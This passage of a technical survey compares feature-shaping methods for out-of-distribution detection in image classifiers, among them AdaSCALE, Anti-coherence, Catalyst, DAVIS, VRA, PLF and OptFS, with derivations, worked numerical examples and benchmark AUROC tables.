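SCALE's factor depends only on how evenly an input's total activation is spread over the features, which on some networks does not separate ID from OOD images. Several rules from 2026, all still designed by hand, therefore add a second source of evidence about each input. AdaSCALE tests whether the largest features stay stable when the image changes slightly. Anti-coherence measures how much of the evidence in the features counts against the predicted class. Catalyst and DAVIS use the variation of activations across the image, before the network averages it away.

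### AdaSCALE: a different percentile for each image

Raising SCALE's percentile raises the ratio r, because fewer features remain in the denominator. Regmi (2026), in *AdaSCALE*, uses this to scale likely ID images more strongly, by giving a higher percentile to images whose largest features are stable:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the pixel values, and select the 5% of values with the least influence.
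2. Shift those values by a fixed amount and run the changed image through the network.
3. Add up how far the largest 1% of the original features have moved. In a ResNet-50, this is about 20 features.
4. Multiply this sum by 10 and add a correction term, the total of the largest 5% of features as they stand after the change, with negative values set to zero. Call the result s.
5. Find F(s), the share of a reference set of ID images whose own s is no higher.

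The percentile is then

p = p_min + (1 − F(s)) · (p_max − p_min).

For a ResNet-50, Regmi set p_min to 80 and p_max to 85. An image less stable than 90% of the reference images gets a percentile of 80.5, and one less stable than only 10% gets 84.5. In the model behind SCALE's theorem, with μ/σ equal to 1, this difference in percentile alone raises the multiplier exp(r) from about 10 to about 16. AdaSCALE-A multiplies the features by exp(r), as SCALE does, while AdaSCALE-L multiplies the logits by r², as LTS does.

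The method needs very little ID data. With 10 reference images instead of 5,000, near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 fell only from 79.0% to 78.5%. The movement of the largest features is a weak detector on its own (72.3% AUROC on near-OOD data and 68.1% on far-OOD), so it is useful mainly for adjusting a better score.

The correction term is harder to justify. Regmi argues that without it, an OOD image with a very large shift would get a very large factor. But under the formula, a large shift lowers the percentile, which normally makes the factor smaller, so this cannot be the reason. The term still helps in practice, especially on newer networks. It raised far-OOD AUROC from 76.4% to 86.8% on ViT-B/16, but only from 95.7% to 96.1% on the ResNet-50. This may be because OOD images have heavier-tailed features on transformers, so that a large total among the top features is itself a sign of an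 OOD image there.

AdaSCALE takes 2.91 times as long as SCALE, because the gradient needs a backward pass and the changed image needs a second forward pass. The gradient step is hardly worth the extra time. When Regmi picked the 5% of pixel values to change at random, AdaSCALE took 1.56 times as long as SCALE, and near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 fell only from 79.0% to 78.7%. Changing the most influential values instead lowered the AUROC to 75.8%.

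### Two tests of AdaSCALE

Regmi tested AdaSCALE on eight ImageNet networks, and Kim and colleagues tested it on ten in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Four networks appear in both tests. The table gives AUROCs for three of them, with Kim and colleagues' results averaged over OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets. The fourth, a ResNet-101, shows the same pattern as the ResNet-50.

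| Network | Method | Regmi, near-OOD | Regmi, far-OOD | Kim and colleagues, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 60.2% | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | SCALE | 74.2% | 95.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | AdaSCALE-A | 79.0% | 96.1% | 88.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | MSP | 68.6% | 84.6% | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | SCALE | 56.2% | 72.3% | 68.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | AdaSCALE-A | 73.1% | 86.8% | 78.6% |
| Swin-B | MSP | 69.8% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
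| Swin-B | SCALE | 61.5% | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Swin-B | AdaSCALE-A | 74.5% | 87.1% | 79.1% |

In both tests, AdaSCALE does much better than SCALE on the two transformers. On the ResNet-50, it is ahead of SCALE in Regmi's test but slightly behind in Kim and colleagues' (AdaSCALE-L, at 89.8%, comes closer to SCALE). AdaSCALE-A is clearly ahead of MSP on both transformers in Regmi's test, but slightly behind it in Kim and colleagues'.

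Part of the difference could come from tuning. Regmi tuned both percentile limits for each network, whereas Kim and colleagues fixed the lower limit at 60, as Regmi recommends for simpler tuning. In Regmi's own test, fixing the lower limit this way reduced the average over eight networks only slightly, from 80.5% to 79.7% on near-OOD data and from 92.7% to 91.8% on far-OOD data.

The choice of test sets probably matters more. Regmi's near-OOD average includes ImageNet-O as well as SSB-hard and NINCO. In Kim and colleagues' results for the ResNet-50, AdaSCALE-A is 0.7 points ahead of SCALE on SSB-hard and 1.1 points behind on NINCO. If the differences are similar in Regmi's test, nearly all of the 4.8-point near-OOD gain on that network comes from ImageNet-O.

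Kim and colleagues report that AdaSCALE-A averages 83.0% over all ten networks, compared with 71.3% for SCALE and 81.0% for MSP. AdaSCALE-A beats MSP on only four networks, ConvNeXt-B and the three with rectified features, but it is at most 2.0 points behind on the other six. It therefore improves on SCALE mainly by avoiding SCALE's worst failures, even though it still computes r from signed sums that can cancel.

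### Anti-coherence: evidence against the predicted class

Kim and colleagues' own method starts from the Absolute Fix, which computes r from absolute values, and then uses the classifier head. Let C₊ be the sum of the positive contributions (weight times feature) to the maximum logit and C₋ the total size of the negative ones, so that the maximum logit is C₊ − C₋, apart from the bias. Anti-coherence is the share that lowers the logit:

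A = C₋ / (C₊ + C₋).

The method replaces the corrected ratio r with r − λA, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It multiplies the features by exp(r − λA), then computes the energy score. This is the same as multiplying by exp(r) and then by exp(−λA), which is 1 when there is no evidence against the class (A = 0) and smaller otherwise.

The two inputs with negative features from the discussion of SCALE's failures show the effect. The familiar one is (2, 1, −1, −1.5), the unfamiliar one is (5, 0.5, −0.5, −4), and the predicted class has the weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). With λ = 3 and the maximum logit as the score, the calculation is:

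| | Familiar (ID) | Unfamiliar (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.75 | 2.5, 0.25, 0.25, −2 |
| C₊ | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C₋ | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| A | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| r from absolute values | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| r − 3A | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Multiplier | 2.12 | 0.91 |
| Original maximum logit | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Final score | 2.65 | 0.91 |

The third feature is negative in both inputs but supports the class because its weight is also negative. In the unfamiliar input, the last feature cancels most of the peak, which raises A. The familiar input's score was about twice the unfamiliar input's with the Absolute Fix alone, and is 2.9 times as large with the penalty added.

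On real images, Kim and colleagues found that A tends to be higher for OOD images even on networks with rectified features, where only negative weights can lower the logit. Adding the penalty to the Absolute Fix raised AUROC by only 0.3 to 0.6 points on the three rectified networks, compared with 1.3 to 5.8 points on the other seven. The largest gain was on Swin-B, from 77.5% to 83.3%.

Over the ten networks, Anti-coherence averages an AUROC of 85.8% and an FPR95 of 52.8%, compared with 81.0% and 65.5% for MSP. It has a higher AUROC than MSP on all ten, although its lead on DeiT3-B is only 0.4 points. CADRef, which does use training data, has a higher average AUROC of 87.1%.

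Grouping the AUROCs by type of network and test set shows where the gains come from:

| Method | Rectified, near | Rectified, far | Others, near | Others, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.4% | 83.8% | 76.1% | 84.6% |
| SCALE | 79.3% | 95.6% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| AdaSCALE-A | 79.1% | 93.1% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| AdaSCALE-L | 79.6% | 94.4% | 74.9% | 82.7% |
| Anti-coherence | 80.0% | 95.9% | 75.1% | 90.3% |

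On the seven networks without rectified features, Anti-coherence improves on MSP by almost six points on far-OOD data but is one point worse on near-OOD data. It is weakest on SSB-hard, where MSP beats it on all seven networks, by 3.6 points on average and by 7.9 on EfficientNet-B1. AdaSCALE-A also beats Anti-coherence there on all seven. For OOD images that closely resemble the training data, users of these networks have no good reason to replace MSP with either method.

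### Anti-coherence on small images, and its settings

On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Anti-coherence reaches an AUROC of 91.6%, compared with 89.6% for the energy score and 86.2% for SCALE. Its FPR95 of 40.7% is no better than the energy score's 40.4%. The settings search chose the 50th percentile and a λ of 12, both at the edges of the ranges Kim and colleagues tried. At the 50th percentile, r can only lie between 1 and 2 on this network, so it can do little harm. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the penalty.

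On CIFAR-100, Anti-coherence ranks eleventh of the thirteen methods, with an AUROC of 79.4% and an FPR95 of 79.8%. The energy score has an AUROC of 79.5%, SCALE 80.6% and AdaSCALE-L 81.6%, the best result. Anti-coherence has the highest AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, but on SVHN it is almost five points behind SCALE.

Kim and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few training images per class for the network to learn good features. This might explain why most methods do worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but it does not explain why Anti-coherence does worse than SCALE on the same features.

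Kim and colleagues emphasise that anti-coherence needs no training data, but they chose its percentile and λ together on OpenOOD's tuning sets, which include OOD images. Their comparison with other tuned methods is fair because they tuned those in the same way, but MSP and the energy score had no settings to tune.

The choice of λ varies a good deal between networks. The search selected 3 for the two ResNets, 5 for DeiT3-B, 8 for three other networks and 12, the largest value available, for the remaining four. In Kim and colleagues' plots for three far-OOD sets, AUROC rose with λ and then levelled off for Swin-B, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-B and BEiTv2-B, so a large value would be fairly safe for these networks. AUROC peaked at a moderate λ and then fell for EfficientNet-B1 and MobileNetV2, most clearly on Textures.

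### Catalyst and DAVIS: what averaging discards

The methods above start from the final feature vector. In a convolutional network, global average pooling produces this vector by averaging each channel over all positions in the image. Different channels can have the same average. For example, channels with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both become a feature of 1, although the first has a maximum of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, while the second has a maximum of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.7.

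Catalyst computes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of every channel and caps these values as ReAct caps features. It then multiplies an existing detection score by their sum. Hassan chose the cap by separating ID images from copies with added noise, so the tuning needs no OOD images. The results below are AUROCs for Catalyst combined with ReAct, averaged over six far-OOD sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

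| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 95.2% | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| SCALE | 96.2% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| Catalyst (mean) + ReAct | 96.4% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| Catalyst (deviation) + ReAct | 97.4% | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Catalyst (maximum) + ReAct | 97.6% | 91.7% | 95.9% |

On CIFAR, the maximum and the deviation clearly work better than the mean, which supports the idea that pooling discards useful information. The ImageNet result does not support it, because the channel means, which are the ordinary features, do slightly better than the other two statistics. On all four ImageNet networks that Hassan tested, the mean and the maximum are within 0.3 points of each other, so most of the gain there must come from multiplying the score by a capped sum of features.

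Catalyst helps less when OOD images resemble the training data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, Hassan found only marginal gains over SCALE. All the networks in these experiments were convolutional.

*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) changes the features instead of the score. One version replaces each channel's mean with its maximum. The other adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, with the multiple again chosen using noisy ID images. The new features then go to the head or to a distance-based detector such as k-NN.

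On an ImageNet ResNet-50, adding the deviation raised SCALE's AUROC over five far-OOD sets only slightly, from 94.7% to 95.0%. The gains were larger on newer networks. With k-NN, AUROC rose from 87.0% to 91.6% on Swin-B and from 86.8% to 90.2% on ConvNeXt-B. Using the maximum instead lowered both results, to 85.5% and 83.2%, so the better statistic depends on the network.

DAVIS's most striking result was on EfficientNet-B0, where adding twice the standard deviation raised SCALE's AUROC from 56.3% to 88.1%. A standard deviation is never negative, so adding it turns many slightly negative features positive. Much of the gain may therefore come from stopping positive and negative features from cancelling out and distorting SCALE's ratio, which the Absolute Fix also does.

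Hassan and colleagues also compared DAVIS with the results published for AdaSCALE. On Swin-B, DAVIS with k-NN had an FPR95 of 31.7%, compared with 46.2% for AdaSCALE, but AdaSCALE was better by 4.5 points on the ResNet-50.

Swin transformers and ConvNeXts still average over positions before the head, so DAVIS can use the variation that averaging removes. A plain ViT skips this step and passes only the class token to the head, so there is no grid of values behind each feature from which to take a maximum or a deviation. The patches have their own output vectors, but the head was not trained on them. Hassan and colleagues leave an extension to such networks for future work, and Kim and colleagues excluded both Catalyst and DAVIS from their ten-network comparison because of this limitation.

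## What would the best shaping function be if the OOD data were known?

The rules described so far began as guesses about what to do with large, small or negative features. Another approach is to define what a shaping function should achieve, assume the distribution of OOD features is known, and solve for the best function. A detector in use doesn't have this distribution, but the solution can explain why the hand-designed rules work and which OOD data they suit.

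Three research groups have derived a best function in this way, each defining "best" differently. All three consider only element-wise functions, so their results do not cover ASH or SCALE.

### Separating average feature values

VRA, which sets low features to zero and caps high ones, comes from such a derivation. Xu and colleagues (a different group from the developers of SCALE) looked for the function g that best separates the average ID feature from the average OOD feature while changing ID features as little as possible. They minimise

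E_ID[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_ID[g(z)] − E_OOD[g(z)]),

where E_ID and E_OOD are averages over ID and OOD features. The squared term measures how far g moves ID features from their original values, and λ sets how much a wider gap counts against that. Without the squared term, the gap could grow without limit.

Both averages are integrals over feature values, so the best output can be worked out separately for each value z. Write p_ID(z) and p_OOD(z) for how common the value is in each kind of data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

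g*(z) = z + λ(1 − p_OOD(z)/p_ID(z)).

The solution raises values that are more common in ID data and lowers values that are more common in OOD data. These made-up ratios, with λ = 0.5, show the effect:

| Feature z | p_OOD/p_ID | g*(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Xu and colleagues estimated the two distributions with histograms, using ImageNet and several OOD datasets. The resulting function lowered small and large features and raised those in between, as in the table. VRA simplifies this function by leaving the features in between unchanged, and a variant, VRA+, adds a constant to them.

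VRA changes extreme values much less than the formula does. If a value is 100 times as common in OOD data as in ID data, g* with λ = 0.5 subtracts 49.5 from it, while VRA only reduces it to the cap.

On the four OOD datasets from the original ReAct experiments, average FPR95 with an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 31.4% for ReAct, 25.5% for VRA and 23.3% for VRA+. Zeroing low values mattered more on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, where ReAct lowered the energy score's AUROC from 88.2% to 83.7%, while VRA raised it to 92.6%.

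Xu and colleagues also tested g* itself, with histograms computed either from all the ID and OOD data or from a random 1% of them. These are the average AUROCs for a DenseNet-101 on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| ID data | Energy score | VRA | g* from 1% of the data | g* from all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 96.5% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 99.7% |
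| ImageNet | 86.2% | 94.6% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

The near-perfect results in the last column probably reflect some overfitting, because the histograms include the test images. With 1% of the data, the histograms leave out most test images, and g* beats VRA by 1.3 to 4 points. But a small sample also makes the histograms less accurate, so the benefit of knowing the OOD distribution may lie between the two columns.

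### Separating average logits

Features affect the detection score only through the head's weights, which VRA's objective leaves out. Zhao and colleagues include them. They describe shaping by a multiplier, θ(z) = f(z)/z, so a multiplier of 1 leaves a feature unchanged and a multiplier of 0 removes it. They find the best multipliers as follows:

1. Take the range between the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles of the training features and divide it into K = 100 intervals of equal width. On a ResNet-50 the range is 0 to 3.88, so each interval is about 0.04 wide.
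2. For each image, add up the contributions (weight times feature) to the maximum logit from the features in each interval. This gives 100 numbers, which add up to the maximum logit apart from the bias and the few features outside the range.
3. Average these numbers over ID images and over OOD images, and subtract the OOD averages from the ID averages. Call the resulting list of differences d.
4. Choose the list of multipliers θ that maximises θ · d, subject to ‖θ‖ = √K.

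The solution is θ = √K · d/‖d‖. Each interval's multiplier is therefore proportional to how much more its features contribute to the logit on ID images than on OOD images.

Without the constraint on the norm, scaling up all the features would widen the gap without improving detection. Zhao and colleagues chose √K because leaving all features unchanged corresponds to a list of K ones, which has that norm. Biases aside, this choice does not affect rankings by maximum logit, but it can affect those by MSP and the energy score, which can change when the logits are scaled.

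The four-feature example from earlier shows the calculation with three intervals. The familiar input is (2, 2, 1, 1), the unfamiliar one is (6.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and all weights are 0.5.

| Interval | Familiar (ID) contribution | Unfamiliar (OOD) contribution | Difference | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.18 |
| 3 to 7 | 0 | 3.2 | −3.2 | −1.26 |

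Shaping changes the familiar input's score from 3.0 to 3.55 and the unfamiliar input's from 3.5 to −4.07. The scores are this far apart only because no interval contains features from both inputs. In real data, ID and OOD features overlap over most of the range, so the differences are smaller relative to the contributions.

The derivation assumes that shaping does not change which class has the highest logit. Zhao and colleagues checked this on 10,000 ImageNet training images, using multipliers computed from ID data alone. That class changed for 6.8% of the images on a ResNet-50 and for 2.8% on average over eight networks. The assumption is reasonable for ID images, but the check did not include OOD images.

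### Why low values change sign

For a ResNet-50 with iNaturalist as the OOD data, the best multipliers are negative for low feature values, so they reverse the sign of these features, most of which VRA would set to zero.

The head's weights explain this. Zhao and colleagues found that features below about 0.5 often have negative weights for the predicted class, so they lower its logit. On average, these weights are more negative for ID images than for OOD images.

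Suppose each image has 500 features with a value of 0.4, and their average weight is −0.05 for ID images and −0.03 for OOD images. These features lower the ID logit by 10 and the OOD logit by 6, which narrows the gap by 4. Setting them to zero removes this loss. Reversing their sign makes them raise the ID logit by 10 and the OOD logit by 6, which widens the gap by 4.

High values tend to have larger weights for ID images, but OOD images have more high values. These effects partly cancel, so the multiplier falls at the top of the range. Zhao and colleagues caution that this describes one ResNet-50 and that the best function may look different on other networks.

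### How close the hand-designed rules come

For a feature value z, ReAct's multiplier is 1 up to the cap c and c/z above it. BFAct's multiplier falls smoothly as z rises, and VRA's is 0 for low values, 1 for intermediate ones and c/z above the cap. Zhao and colleagues plotted these beside their optimum for the ResNet-50, rescaling the multipliers to make the curves easier to compare, and judged by eye that all three rules approximate it. ReAct and BFAct reproduce only the decline at high values, while VRA also suppresses low ones.

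The optimum did not give the best detection results. Zhao and colleagues computed the multipliers from ImageNet and iNaturalist and tested them on eight OOD datasets. On the ResNet-50, their average AUROC was 88.1%, above ReAct (86.5%) but below VRA (88.6%) and ASH-S (90.3%). VRA did better even on iNaturalist, with 97.1% against 96.5%, although unlike the optimum it had not used iNaturalist data.

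Part of the difference may come from the scores, since the hand-designed rules used the energy score and the optimum used the maximum logit. The optimum also maximises only the average gap between logits, so a function with a smaller gap can detect OOD images better if its scores vary less. Zhao and colleagues suggest a different objective, such as log loss or hinge loss, might make better use of OOD data.

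### Separating whole distributions

One can also compare the whole distributions of shaped ID and OOD features, rather than only their averages. *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi, 2025) introduced such an objective. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the work and tested it more widely.

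They treat the shaped feature Z̃ as random. Given an original feature value z, it follows a normal distribution with mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z). Ordinary shaping corresponds to using μ(z) without noise. If Y records whether the input is ID or OOD, the loss to minimise is

L = −D + α[I(Z; Z̃) − βI(Z̃; Y)].

Its parts are:

- **D**, the divergence between the shaped ID and OOD features. It is KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), where p and q are the two distributions and KL(p‖q) = ∫ p log(p/q). It is zero if they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.
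- **I(Z; Z̃)**, the mutual information between the original and the shaped feature, which measures how much the shaped feature reveals about the original value.
- **I(Z̃; Y)**, the mutual information between the shaped feature and Y, which measures how much the shaped feature reveals about whether the input is ID or OOD.

The expression in brackets is called the information bottleneck. It is lowest when the shaped feature discards detail about the original value but keeps what helps to distinguish ID from OOD inputs. α sets the strength of this penalty, and β sets the weight of the useful information within it.

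A simple case shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose that ID and OOD features are normal with standard deviation 1 and means one unit apart, that shaping multiplies them by W, and that the added noise also has standard deviation 1. The divergence is W²/(1 + W²), which is 0.5 for W = 1, 0.9 for W = 3 and 0.99 for W = 10. It keeps rising with W, so no W is best. Mondal and colleagues' formula for I(Z; Z̃) gives ½ log(1 + W²), which is 0.35, 1.15 and 2.31 for the same values of W. Because I(Z; Z̃) keeps growing while the divergence levels off, there is a best W once the penalty is included.

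In this case the divergence approaches 1, the divergence of the original features. No processing can raise it further, because processing a feature cannot make its ID and OOD distributions easier to tell apart. The divergence alone therefore gives no reason to shape the features. The shape comes from the trade-off with compression, so in this theory shaping removes irrelevant detail, whereas in the other two derivations it widens a gap.

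The loss also doesn't determine the sign or scale of the shaped features. Reversing the sign of μ, or multiplying μ and σ by the same positive number, doesn't change any term in the loss, but either could change the energy score considerably. The numerical search starts from unshaped features, which probably determines the sign in practice. Mondal and colleagues leave the detection score out of the theory and name it as future work.

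### Which OOD data lead to which rule

To solve the problem, Mondal and colleagues assume that the features are independent of one another within ID data and within OOD data. They also assume that all features have the same distribution, so that one function serves for all of them, and that ID features are normal. They then find μ and σ by gradient descent for three possible distributions of OOD features:

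| OOD features | Shape at low values | High values, weak penalty | High values, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a different mean | rises steadily | falls | levels off |
| Laplace | zero, then a jump | falls | levels off |
| Inverse Gaussian | close to zero | falls | levels off |

A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, so extreme values are more common. Mondal and colleagues use the inverse Gaussian distribution to model an OOD feature's distance from the ID mean, so they assume OOD features are rare near that mean and common further away. They propose it for cases where nothing is known about the OOD data.

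With a strong penalty, the function levels off at high values for all three distributions, much as ReAct's does. When OOD features are heavy-tailed, the function sets low values to zero, as VRA and ASH do. On this account, ReAct suits normally distributed OOD features and a strong penalty, while VRA suits features with heavier tails.

The ratio of OOD to ID density suggests why heavy tails lead to zeroing. In the Laplace example, ID features have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.66, and OOD features have mean 0 and scale 1. The ratio is 0.83 at a feature value of 0, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.96 at 1, but 11 at 2. Values between 0 and 1 give similarly weak evidence, so merging them loses little information. In the normal example, the ID mean is −0.5, the OOD mean is 0.5, and both standard deviations are 0.5. The ratio is 1 at a feature value of 0, 7.4 at 0.5 and 55 at 1, so merging those values would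 lose much more.

Mondal and colleagues tested the role of the penalty by adding noise to ImageNet images and treating the noisy images as OOD data for a ResNet-50. More noise produced larger spikes in the features, and the best shaping function compressed them more. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that ReAct works by limiting erratic peaks. However, the test used only one network and artificial noise, and the analysis assumed that OOD features follow a Laplace distribution.

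### Do real features fit the assumptions?

Mondal and colleagues plotted the features of four ImageNet networks. ResNet-50 fits the theory well, since its ID features resemble the positive half of a normal distribution and its OOD features the positive half of a Laplace distribution. On ViT-B/16, both kinds look normally distributed but with different spreads. On MobileNetV2, even the ID features look Laplace-distributed, and on ViT-L/16 both kinds have far too many values near zero.

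In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested whether features are normally distributed within each class, as the Mahalanobis detector assumes. The features of a SwinV2-B and a DeiT3 had much heavier tails than a normal distribution. Those of a ViT-B/16 trained with a carefully chosen mix of data augmentation and regularisation were close to normal, so normality depends on training as well as architecture. These results test Mondal and colleagues' assumption only indirectly, because it concerns features from all classes together.

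Müller and Hein's results also cast doubt on independence. If a SwinV2-B's 1,024 features varied independently, unusually large and small ones would mostly balance out, and the feature vectors of images in the same class would have similar lengths. The actual lengths varied widely, which suggests that many features tend to be large or small together. Layer normalisation also rules out exact independence, because it centres each input's features. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi say a future version of the theory could include correlations between features.

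### PLF: one function for several kinds of OOD data

The best functions for the three OOD distributions can all be approximated by a few straight lines. Mondal and colleagues therefore propose PLF, a piecewise linear function with two breakpoints, z₁ and z₂:

- Below z₁, it is a straight line from y_start, its value at zero, to y_end − Δy.
- At z₁, it jumps up by Δy to y_end and then continues with slope m₁.
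- From z₂ onwards, it continues without a jump, with slope m₂.

The seven settings are y_start, y_end, Δy, m₁, m₂ and two numbers that place the breakpoints at percentiles of the absolute ID features. ReAct and VRA are special cases with m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0. ReAct leaves values below z₁ unchanged, while VRA sets them to zero and then jumps to z₁. A negative y_start can reverse the sign of low values, as in Zhao and colleagues' optimum, and a negative m₂ makes the function fall at high values.

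On OpenOOD, Mondal and colleagues chose the settings by AUROC on the benchmark's tuning sets, which contain OOD images. They used Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next. The search tried 100 combinations, the first 80 at random.

The theory suggests the general form of PLF, but the tuning set determines the actual function, so PLF is not a solution to the information-theoretic problem. Its good results on MobileNetV2 and ViT-L/16, whose features do not fit the theory, are more evidence for using a flexible, well-tuned function than for the theory.

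### PLF on OpenOOD

The table shows Mondal and colleagues' AUROCs, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD test sets. They use the version of ASH in OpenOOD's standard comparison.

| Setup | MSP | Energy score | ReAct | VRA | ASH | k-NN | PLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 77.4% | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.6% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
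| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 87.5% | 88.1% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 84.0% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 88.7% | 82.5% | 89.0% |

The ImageNet-200 row weights all five test sets equally. Mondal and colleagues' published averages do the same for PLF and VRA but give the far-OOD sets more weight for the other methods, which puts ASH ahead of PLF at 90.1%.

PLF does better than ReAct and VRA in all four setups, though by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it beats the energy score by 1.4 points, which is about one standard deviation of its own result. It gains most on ImageNet-1K, where its AUROC is 78.2% on near-OOD data and 96.2% on far-OOD data.

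The comparison leaves out SCALE, which had higher averages in Guglielmo and Masana's tests on three of the four setups, including 90.4% on ImageNet-1K. But SCALE reached only 85.2% on CIFAR-10. PLF avoids such failures, although it is not the best shaping method on most of these networks.

Mondal and colleagues also tested PLF on Zhao and colleagues' eight ImageNet OOD datasets, this time using noise images to choose its settings. PLF reached 81.1% on ViT-B/16 and 83.9% on ViT-L/16, compared with 77.4% and 78.4% for MSP. PLF does not fail on these networks as VRA does, partly because Mondal and colleagues tuned it separately for each one.

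On small MLP-Mixers trained on CIFAR, PLF did worse than the energy score (81.7% against 82.8% on CIFAR-10, and 73.5% against 75.3% on CIFAR-100), even though the tuning data came from iSUN, one of the eight test datasets.

### PLF on altered images of familiar classes

Mondal and colleagues also tested detectors on covariate shift, meaning images of known classes that look different from the training images. OpenOOD's standard tests exclude such images and its full-spectrum tests count them as ID, so this is a different task. They used three ImageNet variants and five sets from BROAD, a benchmark that includes adversarial attacks and generated images. They ran the tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and kept PLF's OpenOOD settings.

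| Test set | Energy score | ReAct | PLF | MSP with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 82.5% | 82.3% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected images) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-R (changes of style) | 87.0% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 83.8% |
| BROAD: AutoAttack (adversarial) | 85.0% | 84.6% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| BROAD: PGD (adversarial) | 57.5% | 59.2% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
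| BROAD: Stable Diffusion (generated) | 73.1% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 70.6% |
| BROAD: BigGAN (generated) | 42.4% | 38.9% | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| BROAD: several labels per image | 66.2% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 61.9% |
| Average of all eight | 69.0% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 71.7% |

PLF has the second-highest average of the 21 detectors in the test, behind MSP with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before computing the softmax. On the five BROAD sets alone, PLF averages 68.2%, compared with 64.8% for the energy score and 69.1% for temperature scaling.

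PLF beats the energy score overall, but it does better on only four of the eight sets and worse on the other four. About two-thirds of its total gain comes from the BigGAN images, where its AUROC is 54.0%, only slightly better than guessing.

### How much the best shape depends on the OOD data

In all three derivations, the best shaping function depends on the distribution of OOD features, so no single function is best for every kind of OOD data. Experimental results conflict on how much this matters in practice.

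The choice of tuning data greatly affected PLF's performance in Mondal and Sundaramoorthi's experiment with radio transmitters. When they tuned PLF on the unknown transmitter's signals from the second day, it had an AUROC of 45.0% and an FPR95 of 99.5% on that transmitter's signals from the first day. ReAct and VRA, which have fewer settings, reached AUROCs of 87.6% and 86.6% in the same test. With the days swapped, PLF had the highest AUROC of the three, at 75.7%. They attribute PLF's poor result on the first day's signals to overfitting, and its AUROC on those signals was 93.2% when they tuned it without any OOD data.

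In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of several detectors changed with the OOD dataset used for tuning.

Zhao and colleagues found that results with the ResNet-50 depended much less on the choice of OOD data. Computing the multipliers from each test dataset, instead of from iNaturalist, changed AUROC by at most 0.3 points on six of the other seven datasets. On the seventh, ImageNet-O, whose makers selected images that fool ImageNet classifiers, AUROC rose from 60.0% to 70.2%. Even multipliers computed from random noise images gave nearly the same average AUROC, 88.2% compared with 88.1%. Zhao and colleagues also derived a version of the objective without the OOD term, for detectors that have no OOD data to learn from.

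## Can a shaping function be computed from in-distribution data alone?

Computing the best multiplier for each range of feature values requires the average contribution of features in that range to the maximum logit, on both ID and OOD images. The ID average is easy to measure on the training set, but a detector's builder usually has no suitable OOD images. Zhao and colleagues therefore leave out the OOD average and compute their shaping function, OptFS, from ID data with a single formula.

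### The closed form

Let a be the list of average ID contributions, one for each of the K intervals, and let b be the same list for OOD images. The OOD-informed multipliers θ maximise θ · (a − b) subject to ‖θ‖ = √K, and OptFS maximises θ · a under the same constraint.

The dot product θ · a equals ‖θ‖ ‖a‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The constraint fixes ‖θ‖ and the training data fix ‖a‖, so only the angle is left to choose. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when θ points in the same direction as a, which gives

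θ = √K · a / ‖a‖.

Each multiplier is therefore proportional to the average ID contribution of its interval. The images need no labels, because the contributions use the weights of the predicted class. After one pass over the training set, the detector stores only the K multipliers and the interval limits. Regmi found that OptFS takes about as long per image as SCALE.

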